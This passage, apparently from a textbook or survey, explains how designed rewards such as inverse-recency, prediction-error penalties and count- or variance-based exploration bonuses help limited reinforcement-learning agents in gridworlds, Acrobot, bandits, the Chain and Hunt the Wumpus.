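This answers part of the objection, since a search can evidently find useful features among useless ones. But random numbers are easy to rule out. A harder test would include many plausible-looking features, such as the time since the last meal or the number of squares visited, to see whether thirst or box-opening still ranked highest.

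Whether the box reward amounts to curiosity is also debatable. It is intrinsic in the sense defined earlier, because opening an empty box scores nothing for the designer, and the behaviour it produces looks like play. But the agent gets the same reward for its thousandth opening as for its first, whether or not it learns anything. It has a fixed liking for one activity rather than a desire to find things out. Neither search set included a reward for novelty, but a later simulation by the same group gave a planning agent one based on inverse recency.

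### Short lives and slow learning

The agents in these two worlds need help because they learn slowly and die early. In the Boxes world, the agent's state consists of its square, its hunger, the condition of each box and whether there is food on its square. That makes up to 36 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,296 states, though some cannot occur. Each state allows six actions, so the table has up to 7,776 entries, and in the constant condition the agent has 10,000 steps to fill them in. Planning depth plays no part because a Q-learner does not plan.

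Singh and colleagues accept that a simple food reward would eventually lead to the best policy if the agent lived long enough in an unchanging world. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say that searching for a reward is particularly useful when lifetimes are short, when the world changes, or when worlds vary from one lifetime to the next. In notes on their article, the bibliographer W. Langdon describes the gain as slight when the world stays the same and larger when it changes or when lives are short.

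If the thirst penalty matters because the agent's life is short, it should matter less to an agent with more time. Booth and colleagues' results fit this. They trained Q-learners in Hungry-Thirsty for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, or 400,000 steps, more than five times as long as the original lifetime. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best of 5,196 reward functions gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step, with no penalty for thirst. This is a food-based reward with a small penalty that encourages exploration. For PPO and A2C, two more modern learning algorithms trained for a million steps each, the best of 107 reward functions gave 1 for having eaten and 0 otherwise.

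Booth and colleagues also restarted the world every 200 steps, which may rescue a stuck agent, so this isn't a clean test of lifespan. The best reward also depended on the agent's other settings. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking of the 5,196 rewards had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

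## Which limits does a curiosity reward make up for?

Rewarding an agent for doing what it has not done lately can make up for an inability to plan far ahead, and for poor eyesight combined with a poor memory. It helps less when the agent's model of the world is wrong in a way that experience cannot correct. The best reward for such an agent mostly keeps it away from what it cannot predict. These results come from five experiments that Sorg and colleagues published in 2010.

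The agents in Hungry-Thirsty and the Boxes world needed help largely because they had little time to learn. In four of the five new experiments, the designer cares only about how often the agent eats in the long run, not how quickly it learns. A better reward can then help only if the agent has a limit that more experience will not remove.

### Agents with and without limits

Sorg and colleagues sort agents by their reward and by the set of designs they are chosen from. An agent has either the objective reward or a designed reward, which is the best one the designer can find. The designer chooses the rest of the agent, such as its learning rule, planning depth and memory, either from the designs they have the resources to run or from every design that is possible in principle. An agent's behavior is a rule that turns each history into an action, so the unlimited set contains every such rule.

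If $V$ is the expected objective return of the best agent of each kind, then

$$V_{\text{bounded, objective}} \;\le\; V_{\text{bounded, designed}} \;\le\; V_{\text{unbounded, designed}} \;=\; V_{\text{unbounded, objective}}.$$

The first inequality is the guarantee from earlier. The second holds because every affordable agent is also a possible one.

The equality at the end means that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a designed reward. The 2010 paper calls this a conjecture, and Sorg later states it outright. This holds because at least one rule for turning histories into actions earns the highest expected objective return, and the unbounded agent with the objective reward follows such a rule by definition. Another reward can only lead it to a rule that is equally good or worse.

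An unbounded agent does not know everything from the start, but its instrumental curiosity already leads it to seek information whenever that best serves its goals. Adding terminal curiosity, a desire for information for its own sake, could only make it explore when exploring does not serve those goals best.

The benefit to a bounded agent is harder to explain. Sorg points out that an agent that is bad at maximising the objective reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too. A planner that looks only three steps ahead for fish also looks only three steps ahead for novelty. However, the designer only needs the agent to eat more fish when rewarded for novelty than when rewarded for fish, even if it is bad at finding novelty.

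Experiments can test whether that ever happens. Ideally, they would compare the best agent possible within the given limits, using the objective reward, with the best combination of agent and reward possible within the same limits. There are usually far too many combinations to search, so Sorg and colleagues fixed the agent's other settings and searched only for the reward. This is enough to show that a limited agent can gain from a special reward, but a designer who could also change the settings might need that reward less.

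### Too few steps ahead

The first test world is a three-by-three grid. Walls turn each row into a corridor that is open only on the left. A worm is at the right end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can move in four directions or eat. Its moves never fail, and it can always see where the worm is. The designer scores one point per worm eaten.

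The agent learns a model by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. It then plans to a fixed depth $d$:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\bigr], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

Here $\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ is the fraction of past attempts at action $a$ in state $s$ that led to $s'$. The formula adds the reward for the next step to the best total the agent could collect in the $d-1$ steps after that. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q_d$, picks at random if several are tied, and plans again on the next step.

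A planning depth of eight is enough to reach the worm from anywhere. The longest walk from one worm to the next is six moves, eating is the seventh action, and the reward counts one step later, when the agent is satiated. An agent with a depth of five can plan a meal only from within three moves of the worm. When it has just eaten, it can see the next worm five or six moves away, but no five-step plan earns any reward. All its actions therefore have equal value, and it moves at random until it comes close enough.

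Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a second source of reward, which they expected to make it search more systematically. The agent reward was

$$R = \beta_O\,\phi_O + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $\phi_O$ is 1 if the agent is satiated and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The two weights, $\beta_O$ and $\beta_c$, are what the designer searches for. The objective reward is the case with $\beta_O = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0$. The term in brackets is the inverse-recency reward:

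| Steps since the agent last did this here ($c$) | Inverse-recency reward ($1 - 1/c$) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

An agent that walks into the same wall twice in a row gets no curiosity reward for the second attempt. Most of the reward returns within ten steps, so it mainly discourages the agent from repeating what it has just done. But the reward is always slightly higher for an action the agent has neglected for longer.

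When the agent plans its next few steps, it treats the current bonuses as fixed, even though taking an action would reset that action's bonus to nearly zero. This keeps planning as simple as before. After each real step, the agent updates the bonuses and plans again.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights at each depth from 0 to 9, using runs of 10,000 steps. They then tested each winning pair over 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials. These longer trials make it unlikely that the winning pairs only looked good through luck in the search.

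The designed reward made no difference at depth 0, where $Q_0$ is zero for every action, so the agent ignores its reward and acts at random. It also made no difference at depths 8 and 9, where the objective reward already leads to the best possible behaviour. Given the layout of the grid, that behaviour takes about 6.3 steps per meal on average. At the depths in between, the designed reward helped a great deal. In some cases an agent with the best reward did at least as well as an agent that used the objective reward and looked two steps further ahead. With five actions, looking two steps further means 25 times as many sequences for a planner that traces each one separately, although a grid this small allows methods that need less computation.

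The gain was therefore largest at an intermediate planning depth. Sorg and colleagues suggest that other limits may follow the same pattern, because an agent must be good enough at pursuing a reward to be guided by it, but not so good that it needs no guidance. This is plausible, but the full curve of gain against depth comes from one nine-square world. Sorg later used a version of that world in which moves sometimes failed and meals counted immediately, so that a depth of seven was enough, and again found no gain at full depth. Bratman and colleagues examined whether the designer should simply make the agent plan more deeply, and found that the answer depends on how much computing time each decision gets.

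The agent in the corridors can see the worm, and once it has learned the map, it has nothing useful left to find out. The inverse-recency reward still helps by making up for the agent's limited planning. It gets the agent out of the dead end and into a position from which its short plans work.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) has terms for this difference. It divides the value of an agent's situation into the value of information, which is how much better the agent can do because of what it has learned, and the value of opportunity, such as being a few steps from a known goal. According to the paper, novelty rewards are popular because common learning algorithms don't account for the value of information. In the corridors with a visible worm, a novelty reward helps mainly with opportunity.

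### A worm the agent cannot see

In the second experiment, the agent can see the worm only when both are on the same square. The world is otherwise the same, and this agent plans ahead without a depth limit. Its remaining weakness is that it treats its current observation as the full state. It knows its square, whether it is hungry and whether a worm is present, but it does not remember which corridor ends it has checked since its last meal.

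An unbounded agent would remember. After eating at the top end, it would check the middle end and then, if necessary, the bottom one. Sorg and colleagues built such an agent for comparison:

| Agent | Meals per step | Steps per meal |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 13.4 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

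With the objective reward, the agent ate fewer than two meals per 200,000 steps, about 1/700 the rate of an agent that acted at random.

The cause is an error in the agent's model that further experience never fully corrects. Suppose that the agent wanders at random until it finds its first worm, at the end of the top corridor. From its counts, it now estimates that stepping into that square sometimes leads to a worm, and that stepping into the other two ends never does. The best plan under this model is to step out of the square and back in. But the next worm is always somewhere else, and it stays there until the agent eats it. After 99 failures and one success, the estimated chance of a worm at the top is still 1%, while the estimate for an end where the agent has never found a worm is zero, so the agent keeps going back to the top. Singh and colleagues describe the model as hallucinating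 food in places where the agent has found food before.

Deeper planning does not help, because the agent still plans from the same false belief. In Sorg's later version of this experiment, agents with the objective reward did worse when they planned several steps ahead than when they planned only one.

The best reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on inverse recency. Only the ratio of the weights matters to this agent, since multiplying its whole reward by a positive number leaves its plans unchanged. Sorg explains that the weight on inverse recency has to be so large because it must outweigh the agent's mistaken expectation of nearby food as well as encourage exploration. This reward doesn't correct the agent's model, but it soon makes stepping in and out of the same square less attractive than going somewhere else. The weight on eating is small but necessary, because without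 it the agent would eat a worm only when it happened to be trying out the eat action.

Singh and colleagues report the same experiment with shorter lives, in which the early period of learning counts towards the score. Over 10,000 steps, the agent ate an average of 1.1 worms with the objective reward, 60.5 when acting at random and 408.7 with the best reward. These totals differ from the long-run rates multiplied by 10,000. The agent with the objective reward eats about once and then gets stuck, so its rate depends almost entirely on the number of steps counted.

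Singh and colleagues compare the search that the best reward produces to depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another. The search is still wasteful, taking 13.4 steps per meal instead of 8.7. One likely reason is that the agent is rewarded for any action it has not taken recently in a given state, even walking into a wall. Sorg later found that rewarding the agent for visiting squares it had not been to recently worked better in the same kind of world.

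Part of the benefit may come from memory rather than curiosity. To calculate the inverse-recency reward, the agent has to record when it last took each action in each state. The agent with the objective reward has no such record. Sorg's later results suggest that the record is crucial, because agents still did poorly at finding the hidden worm when the reward could depend on their current observation and action but not on their past. A designer could instead add the record to the agent's state, but the number of states would grow enormously, and the agent would have to learn about each one. The inverse-recency reward avoids this by summarizing the past without changing the states the agent plans with.

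### The older bonus for neglected actions

The idea of rewarding neglected actions goes back at least to 1990, when Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented a family of agents called Dyna. A Dyna agent learns a model of the world and practises on it. In the paper's experiments, it took ten imaginary steps for every real one and learned from both.

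One version, Dyna-Q+, added a bonus of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ to the reward for an action, where $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last actually took that action in that state, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The bonus is ten times as large after 100 steps as after one. Because Sutton's bonus grows without limit, any action eventually becomes worth trying again, however good the alternatives are. Inverse recency, by contrast, always stays below 1.

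Sutton tested the agents in mazes that changed. In one, a barrier closed the short path to the goal after 1,000 steps, and a longer path opened. Dyna-Q agents found the new path after about 800 steps, with or without the bonus. In another maze, only a long path was open for the first 3,000 steps, after which a shortcut also opened. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. The others had a route that still worked, so nothing prompted them to look for a better one.

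While the second maze stayed the same, the agent with the bonus reached the goal slightly less often than the agent without it, because it kept going back to check for changes. Sutton concluded that the agent with the bonus would eventually do worse than the other agent in a world that never changed, and suggested adjusting $\epsilon$ to how changeable the world was.

Sorg interprets this as an early case of a reward that makes up for a limit, since Sutton's agent otherwise treated the world as unchanging. The hidden worm poses much the same problem. To an agent that does not remember where it has looked, worms seem to come and go for no reason.

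In both cases the agent should never stop exploring. This is unusual, because many exploration bonuses, including those with mathematical guarantees, shrink as the agent gains experience. A shrinking bonus suits an agent that needs to learn a fixed map. In the corridors, the agent soon learns the map but must search again for each new worm. Some of the behavior the inverse-recency reward produces is therefore closer to routine checking than to curiosity, since the agent returns to places it knows well in case something there has changed.

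### Places the agent cannot learn to predict

In the next two experiments, the agent can see the food and plan without a depth limit, but its model rests on a false assumption about one part of the world.

In Dark Room, the worm alternates between the top right and bottom right corners. Each move has a one-in-ten chance of sending the agent in a random direction. Between the two corners is a two-square dark room, and the agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both squares. The agent assumes that its next location depends only on its current reading and action, which is false inside the room. With the objective reward, it never learns to cross the room. It repeatedly enters and leaves on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. There is a longer route around the room that it could predict well.

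In Windy World, the obstacle is a fan. Its wind always blows away from the worm, and on the fan's square it pushes the agent back on 95% of its moves. In the agent's model, the worm's location does not affect where the agent lands. The agent with the objective reward keeps trying to push past the fan, although walking around it would be quicker.

Sorg and colleagues let the reward depend on eating, on how badly the agent's model had predicted similar steps, and on novelty. The novelty term is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in similar circumstances. They included it because every agent begins with a bad model, and an agent that only avoided what it could not predict might never learn anything.

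The measure of bad prediction has to distinguish a wrong model from ordinary chance. Suppose a move succeeds 90% of the time and the model correctly gives it a probability of 0.9. When the move succeeds, the prediction was too low by 0.1, and when it fails, the prediction was too high by 0.9. On average the error is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-0.9) = 0.$$

The agent keeps a running average of these signed errors, so the effects of chance largely cancel out. But if the model gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and that outcome has happened on every recent attempt, the running average climbs towards 0.5. The measure is this running average squared, then averaged over the three things the agent predicts: its location, the food's location and its hunger.

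These are the rewards and the resulting meals per step:

| Agent reward | Weight on eating | Weight on bad prediction | Weight on novelty | Dark Room | Windy World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy World | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
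| Rounded version of both | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |

With the designed rewards, the agent takes the long way around the trap. The best agent that always avoids the trap earns 0.0903 in Dark Room and 0.0826 in Windy World, so the agent with the designed rewards earns nearly all of what is available without crossing it. An unbounded agent might do better still in Dark Room, since it could track its position and cross the trap, but Sorg did not build one.

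The weights make the penalty look harsher than it is, because the measures they multiply differ in size. If the running error is 0.5 for the agent's location and zero for the other two predictions, the measure is 0.25/3, or about 0.083, and the Dark Room penalty is about 0.08 per step. That is nearly a third of the reward for a meal. The novelty bonus is 0.047 the first time the agent tries something and under 0.005 by the tenth. At that level of error, the penalty would be larger than the bonus even on the first try, and it would last as long as the predictions stayed bad.

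Sorg likens this kind of reward to anxiety, which describes it better than curiosity does. A curious agent would approach what it could not predict in order to understand it. Bratman and colleagues, who used the same measure in a later experiment, note that a positive weight on it would encourage this behavior. The search for the best reward allowed positive weights, but the best one it found in both worlds was strongly negative.

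Whether to reward or penalize an agent for visiting places it predicts badly depends on whether more experience would improve its predictions. If a place is hard to predict only because the agent has hardly been there, the agent should explore it. But more visits to the dark room won't help, because the sensor gives the same reading in both squares. An agent rewarded for unpredictability might never leave. The small novelty bonus encourages the agent to explore unfamiliar places, and the penalty discourages it from visiting places that stay unpredictable.

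The penalty works only because both worlds have a route around the dark room. If the only route to the worm led through it, an agent that avoided the room would starve, while one that wandered inside would sometimes eat. The two worlds are also similar enough that the rounded reward's success in both is unsurprising. Sorg and colleagues call it a small, preliminary sign that such rewards can carry over to other environments. As with the boxes, people chose the ingredients of the reward by looking at how the agent failed and devising a measure to detect that failure.

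Penalties of this kind are now common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as $r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures how uncertain the learned model is and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the agent may plan around rewarding events that exist only in its model. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a method of this type with a guarantee on the resulting policy. If the model is perfect and $u$ is zero everywhere, the penalty disappears and the method recovers the best policy, which fits the rule that an agent without limits needs no special reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the same approach to train real robots. Unlike in Dark Room, the uncertainty in these methods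 usually comes from a shortage of data, but the agent cannot collect more while it trains, so it again makes sense to avoid what is uncertain.

In principle, a reward can cancel out any error in a model. Sorg proves this with a simple construction. Choose any scores $C(s,a)$ that rank the desired action highest in every state, and set the agent reward to

$$R(s,a) = C(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} C(s',a').$$

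Moving the last term to the other side gives the equation that an unlimited planner solves, with $C$ in place of $Q$. The planner therefore computes exactly the scores the designer chose, however wrong $\hat{T}$ is, and takes the desired action.

But such a reward needs a separate number for every pair of state and action, which came to 324 numbers in one of Sorg's small foraging worlds. To choose them, the designer has to know or discover what the agent should do everywhere. The reward then effectively encodes a policy, and it would be useless in a world with a different layout. The three weights for Dark Room are more interesting because they contain no information about where the room is.

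### When the useful reward has nothing to do with novelty

Sorg and colleagues designed the four foraging worlds to bring out particular weaknesses, but for the fifth experiment they used Acrobot, a standard test problem. Acrobot is a simulated two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint and has a motor only at the elbow. The agent has to swing the tip of the arm to one link's length above the fixed joint. The designer counts the total steps the agent takes to do this 50 times, and fewer is better, so the speed of learning matters here too.

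The agent uses Q-learning. The joints can have any angle and speed, so the agent cannot keep a table with one entry per state. Instead, it divides each angle and speed into bins and learns values for combinations of bins. With few bins, it generalises quickly from one situation to another but confuses situations that call for different actions. More bins reduce the confusion but slow the learning, so the best number is not obvious.

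The objective reward is −1 per step. The alternatives were a constant plus a multiple of the tip's height, which runs from −1 to 1 with the goal at 0.5. None of them rewarded novelty. The best reward was about −0.1 plus the height, at every resolution that Sorg and colleagues tried. The agent can tell from this reward straight away whether the arm is swinging higher, whereas the objective reward is the same on every step until the arm reaches the goal. The thirst penalty probably helped in the same way.

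The height reward helped at every resolution except the coarsest, two bins per quantity, where the agent's value estimates were too crude for it to help. The planner with a depth of zero was also too limited for any reward to help. At many of the other resolutions, changing the reward helped more than changing the number of bins.

The height reward could keep a perfect agent from ever finishing the task. The reward is positive whenever the arm's tip is above 0.1, and the goal is at 0.5. The agent does not discount later rewards, so if it could hold the tip just below the goal, it would earn more by staying there indefinitely than by finishing. The reward is safe for this Q-learner, probably because balancing the arm there is much harder than swinging it past the goal.

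## Can a curiosity bonus be derived instead of found by search?

In the experiments so far, people guessed what kind of reward might help an agent, then searched for the best weights. Researchers have derived the form of the reward mathematically for one common limit, an agent's failure to plan for its own learning. They compare a perfect learner with an approximation that needs less computation, and work out how large a bonus the approximation needs to make up the difference. Designers can use the result to decide what the bonus should measure and how quickly it should fade, but it is a poor guide to the bonus's size, which they still have to find by trial.

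### A perfect learner and a cheap imitation

Suppose an agent does not know which world it is in, but does know which worlds are possible and how likely each one is. These probabilities are its *prior*. It updates them by Bayes' rule after every step, and the updated probabilities are its *belief*, $b$. A *Bayes-optimal* learner plans over its state and its belief together:

$$Q^*(s,b,a) = R_b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_b(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',b',a')$$

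Here $R_b$ and $T_b$ are the reward and the transition probabilities averaged over possible worlds, weighted by the agent's belief. The right-hand side includes $b'$, the belief the agent will hold after it has seen what happens, so the agent takes into account that it will know more later and can act on that knowledge. It values information exactly as much as the extra reward the information leads to, so, like any unbounded agent, it does not need a separate reward for novelty.

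*BAMDP Shaping* gives the example of a caterpillar that has hatched on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten a nearby bush is better. A Bayes-optimal caterpillar that cares enough about later meals will check the bush, because it can stay there if the bush is better and return to the weed if not. One that cares mostly about its next meal will stay on the weed, and may live beside a better bush without finding out. Both act optimally given what they know and want, so a Bayes-optimal learner will not always discover the best policy for its world.

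This ideal is hard to compute because the agent is always learning. It rarely returns to a belief it has held before, so the planner has to treat almost every possible future separately. With six actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are $12^{10}$, or about 62 billion, futures only ten steps long.

The approximation that needs less computation plans with the *average model* (or mean MDP). Its equation is the same except that $b$ replaces $b'$ on the right. The agent still updates its belief after every real step, but whenever it plans, it assumes that its present belief will never change. This leaves an ordinary planning problem whose only states are those of the world. Because the agent's plans include no learning, they give no value to gathering information.

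### Two arms and ten pulls

A slot machine with two arms shows the drawback of this. The agent knows that the first arm pays 0.55 on every pull. The second pays either 1 or 0, and the agent considers every probability of getting a 1 equally likely, so it expects 0.5 on average. The agent has ten pulls left.

An average-model planner compares 0.55 with 0.5 and pulls the known arm. It learns nothing from this, so it makes the same choice every time and collects 5.5 in total.

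Now suppose it tries the unknown arm once. This costs it 0.05 on average. If the arm pays, the agent's estimate for it rises to 2/3, and if not, the estimate drops to 1/3. If the agent then keeps whichever arm looks better, it earns 2/3 per pull in the first case and 0.55 in the second, an average of 0.6083. Its expected total is

$$0.5 + 9 \times 0.6083 = 5.975.$$

A Bayes-optimal learner does slightly better, with an expected total of 6.09, because it keeps reconsidering. For example, it stays with the unknown arm after two wins and two losses but switches to the known arm after three wins and three losses, although its estimate is 0.5 in both cases. After the six pulls, it has four left instead of six, and one more result would change its estimate less. If it had only one pull in total, it would take the known arm.

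The average-model planner can get nearly the same result from a bonus. Add $\beta/(n+1)$ to the estimated payoff of the unknown arm, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. Any $\beta$ above 0.05 makes the agent try the arm. With $\beta = 0.2$, the arm first looks worth 0.7. After one loss it looks worth 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43, so the agent goes back to the known arm for good. These are the expected totals for bonuses of different sizes:

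| Size of bonus ($\beta$) | Expected total from ten pulls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 |
| 0.2 | 6.09 |
| 1 | 5.86 |
| 10 | 5.00 |

With $\beta = 0.2$ the agent comes within 0.01 of the Bayes-optimal total without calculating the value of the information. The bonus makes it favor the arm it knows less about. With $\beta = 1$ it favors that arm too strongly and keeps pulling it even after two losses in a row. With $\beta = 10$ it never stops pulling it, and does worse than with no bonus.

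The agent also ignores how many pulls remain. With one pull left and an untried arm, it would still try that arm, losing 0.05 on average to gain information it could never use.

### How quickly should the bonus fade?

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, derived a bonus of $\beta/(n+1)$ for worlds with many states. Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state, plus some imaginary tries that represent its prior. The bonus shrinks at this rate because the benefit of another try does too. After $n$ tries, one more changes the agent's predicted probabilities by at most $2/(n+1)$ in total.

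They proved that $\beta = 2H^2$ is large enough to cover everything a Bayes-optimal learner could gain by learning, where $H$ is the number of steps the agent plans ahead. An agent with this bonus performs nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal learner on all but a limited number of steps, and that number grows only polynomially with the size of the world.

*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) analyses a method whose bonus fades more slowly, as $\beta/\sqrt{n}$. After 100 tries, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.1, while $1/(n+1)$ is about 0.01. The slower rate matches the size of chance errors, because the average of $n$ random payoffs is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the bonus is much smaller than this error, an unlucky run can make the agent abandon a good action.

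Kolter and Ng prove that this can happen, again with two arms. Suppose that one arm gives a reward of 1 on three-quarters of pulls, the other always gives 0.71, and the bonus is $1/n$. After 22 pulls of the risky arm, there is at least a 15% chance that the agent's estimate plus the bonus is below 0.71. The agent then switches to the safe arm and learns nothing more about the risky one, so the estimate and bonus stay the same and it never switches back. Kolter and Ng show that any bonus that fades faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ has this weakness, though they call the case extreme and note that the loss per step is small.

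Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wants. A Bayes-optimal learner can also settle for the worse arm, as the impatient caterpillar does, because it stops exploring when it no longer expects to gain. So $1/(n+1)$ is suitable for imitating the Bayes-optimal learner, and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a designer who insists on eventually getting close to the best policy for the actual world. The price of the second is a lot more exploration. (Neither bonus suits a world that keeps changing, where an agent needs a reward that recovers over time, such as inverse recency.)

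The same question has recently come up for rewards based on information. In active inference, a theory of how brains work, an agent values an action partly for how much it expects to learn by taking that action. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) measured this as the expected information gain about how the world responds to actions. They proved that this gain shrinks roughly as $1/n$. If the gain has a fixed weight, an agent that always takes the action with the highest total value can permanently abandon the best action.

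A suitably scaled square root of the information gain solves this problem, but when the goal stays the same, its guarantee is somewhat weaker than that of a bonus tailored to the goal. The information-gain bonus has the advantage if an opponent can see what the agent has learned before choosing the agent's next goal. A tailored bonus can leave the agent ignorant of exactly what the new goal requires, whereas information gain does not depend on the goal. The mathematical justification for valuing knowledge in general is therefore much stronger when an agent cannot foresee what it will need to know.

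### Rewarding doubt instead of counting tries

Counting tries is a crude way to measure ignorance. An agent may be sure what an action does without ever having tried it, or still be unsure after many tries. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bonus that comes directly from the agent's belief:

$$\text{bonus}(s,a) = \beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a) + \beta_T \sqrt{\sum_{s'} \sigma_T^2(s' \mid s,a)}$$

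Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the action's expected reward across the worlds the agent considers possible, and $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the probability of each next state across those worlds. The bonus is large when the action's effects differ widely from one possible world to another.

The agent gets no bonus for ordinary randomness. If it knows that a coin is fair, it can't predict the next toss, but all its possible worlds give heads a probability of 0.5, so the standard deviation across them is zero. If the agent considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.29, and it shrinks as the agent sees more tosses.

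How fast the bonus shrinks depends on the prior. If the prior treats each action in each state as independent, the bonus shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Strehl and Littman's bonus shrinks at the same rate, though they did not derive it from Bayesian planning. Sorg sees this as a new explanation of their bonus, which is that it makes up for the limits of the average model. If the agent knows that its world is deterministic, the bonus for an action in a given state drops to zero after one try. If the prior links different states, an observation in one can raise or lower the bonus in another.

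### Why the bonus works

The proof that this bonus leads to efficient exploration has three steps. The first uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity $X$ lands far from its mean $\mu$:

$$\Pr(|X - \mu| \ge \eta) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\eta^2}$$

Setting $\eta = \sigma/\sqrt{\rho}$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\rho$. For example, with $\rho = 0.01$, there is at least a 99% probability that the true expected reward of an action is within ten standard deviations of the average model's estimate. A bonus of $10\,\sigma_R$ would therefore cover an error of that size. Errors about the next state need a larger multiplier because they affect all later rewards.

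The second step is optimism. If the bonus covers the error for every action in every state, the agent's estimate of what it can achieve is never too low, so the agent won't ignore a good option by underrating it.

The third step limits how long the agent can be wrong. An estimate that is too high owes the excess to bonuses for actions the agent has not tried enough. If the agent's plan is likely to lead to those actions, it will soon try them, and the bonuses will shrink. If the plan is unlikely to lead to them, the excess is small and the plan is nearly as good as it looks. Each action in each state needs a certain number of tries, $C(s,a)$, before its bonus is negligible, so the agent can only run out of things to be wrong about. Let $N$ be the sum of these numbers over all states and actions, and let $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when the discount factor is 0.99. The number of steps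 on which the agent's policy is more than $4\epsilon$ worse than the best possible one is at most of the order of

$$\frac{N L^2}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{L}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

and this holds with a probability of at least $1 - 4\delta$.

The standard here is the best policy for the actual world, while Kolter and Ng measure their agent against the Bayes-optimal learner. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that Kolter and Ng's agent meets its standard sooner.

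The theorem assumes that the world is actually drawn from the prior. It also assumes that experience with one action never increases the number of tries another action needs, which Sorg and colleagues expect to be reasonable for many priors that link different places. The agent must be able to solve the average model completely, so the theorem does not cover the short-sighted planners from the corridors. The bonus in the theorem makes up only for a failure to foresee learning.

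An agent could also satisfy the theorem and still do very badly in a world where mistakes are permanent. The theorem measures each policy from the agent's current state. If the agent explores its way into a fatal pit, that may count as only a few poor steps, because every policy is equally good once the agent is dead.

### The Chain and the Wumpus

Sorg and colleagues tested the bonus in two worlds. The first, the Chain, is a row of five states. One action moves the agent forward along the row and gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes it at the far end. The other sends the agent back to the start and gives a reward of 0.2. A fifth of the time, the agent slips and gets the result of the other action. The best policy is always to move forward, but an agent that has not yet reached the far end can easily settle for the reward of 0.2.

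The second world, Hunt the Wumpus, comes from an old computer game. The agent explores a cave made up of a four-by-four grid of squares. One square contains the Wumpus, which eats anyone who enters, and each square has a 20% chance of containing a deadly pit. The agent notices a stench next to the Wumpus and a breeze next to a pit, but can't tell which direction they come from. It has one arrow, which flies the length of the cave. The designer scores 1 point if the arrow kills the Wumpus, and loses 0.01 on each of the other steps before the game ends. Each game has a new layout, so dying in one game doesn't teach the agent where the dangers are in the next.

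All the agents received the same prior and updated it correctly. They differed only in how they planned. One of them, BOSS, has no bonus: it draws several possible worlds from its belief and plans as if it could choose, in each state, which of them is real. The Chain scores are average totals over 1,000 steps, and the Wumpus scores are averages per game:

| Agent | Chain, separate prior for each action in each state | Chain, one unknown slip rate | Hunt the Wumpus |
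|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, no bonus | 3,078 | 3,642 | 0.266 |
| Bonus fading as $1/n$ | 3,430 | 3,645 | 0.293 |
| Bonus fading as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 3,462 | 3,645 | 0.291 |
| Bonus for spread of belief | 3,465 | 3,645 | 0.508 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 3,657 | 0.183 |

An agent that knew the Chain from the start would earn 3,677. With the separate priors, the bonus for spread of belief closes about two-thirds of the gap between the score of the agent without a bonus and this maximum. The scores for the three bonuses are too close to rank, since the standard errors are between 20 and 50. When the slip rate is the only thing the agent doesn't know, a bonus makes almost no difference, because every action gives it evidence about that rate and it learns enough without trying to.

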